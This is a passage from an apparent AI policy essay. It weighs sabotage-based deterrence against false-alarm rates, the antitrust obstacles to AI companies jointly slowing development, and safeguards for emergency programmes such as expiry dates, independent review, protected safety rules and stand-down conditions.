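This approach is attractive because it needs little trust and gives both countries a reason to let inspectors in, since a government that can show it isn't building superintelligence is less likely to be attacked. But nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone would recognise a nuclear strike. With AI, no one can say when an ordinary training run becomes a bid for world domination, and a decisive improvement in software might be invisible from outside.

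False alarms could be common. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is making such a bid, and that intelligence agencies would detect a real bid 80% of the time and report one 10% of the time when there is none. About 30% of their alarms would be real (0.04 ÷ 0.135), so about seven in ten attacks launched in response to an alarm would hit a country that was not making a bid.

This is a reason to make inspections and the incident channel work first, though it doesn't rule out sabotage as a last resort. The threat of sabotage may exist whether or not it is official policy. A government could cheaply adopt the safest parts of the proposal now, such as building data centres away from cities and telling Beijing which actions it would find alarming.

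### Letting American companies slow down together

American companies could break competition law by agreeing to slow down together, because customers lose choice and pay more when competitors hold back a product. In 1978, the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a defence for engineers who had banned competitive bidding.

The dispute reached the courts in September 2026, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Executives' public support for the same policy is weak evidence of a secret deal. Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman had said safety work needn't wait for one.

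Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but wanted guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, because companies allowed to discuss how fast to develop models could also discuss prices or how to keep out a start-up. Guidance could let them share security warnings and test results while leaving agreements on release dates to the government.

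A law that applied to every large developer would mostly avoid the antitrust problem, since companies don't need to agree with each other to obey the same rule. The Defense Production Act could also, in principle, help companies slow down. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants some protection from antitrust claims. The government sponsored such an agreement for medical supplies in 2020.

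### Limits on emergency measures

Some measures may pass the test only because the danger looks urgent now. Congress can limit the harm these measures do if the danger turns out to be smaller, mainly by deciding before a programme starts how it will end.

Expiry dates work only if renewal takes effort. A national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have kept one over Iran going since 1979. A programme should therefore end unless Congress votes to continue it. The government already sets end dates when it eases trade burdens. After trade talks with China, the Commerce Department suspended an export rule on the subsidiaries of restricted companies for one year (Swanson, 2025), and some tariff cuts on machinery last until the end of 2027 (Zawya, 2026). End dates would suit restrictions too. A two-year limit on the FCC's robot restriction, for instance,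 would give the government time to write a proper security standard and a reason to finish it.

**Independent review** gives Congress evidence to base its vote on. After the attacks of September 2001, American intelligence agencies collected records of most Americans' phone calls. A federal privacy board studied the programme and reported in 2014 that it had found no case in which the phone records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The programme's legal authority was due to expire in 2015, so Congress had to decide whether to renew it, and it ended the bulk collection. The board had access to secret files and didn't run the programme. An AI programme would need reviewers with the same access, and at least some of them should have no stake in an AI company.

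**Protected safety rules** are rules that no emergency order can waive. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can set aside any requirement that isn't in a statute, so Congress would have to write the most important rules into law. Good candidates are tests for dangerous abilities before a model's release, prompt reports of serious incidents, and human approval for the use of nuclear weapons. The list should be short, because if it included every form an agency uses, officials would have a good excuse to ignore it in a real emergency.

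**Conditions for standing down** should be specific enough for an opponent of the programme to check. For an AGI project, Congress might require a halt if American models stayed more than 18 months ahead for a year and nobody had found signs that China was pooling its chips. For robotics, Congress might end the import limits once American and allied suppliers could meet a stated share of wartime demand for magnets, motors and gears. The agency that runs a programme shouldn't measure its success, since the Air Force's estimates of Soviet missiles were highest when it wanted more missiles of its own. Congress should also decide what happens to the staff and factories afterwards, because people with nowhere else to go will find reasons to carry on. Joseph Rotblat could leave the Manhattan Project because he had a university to go back to.
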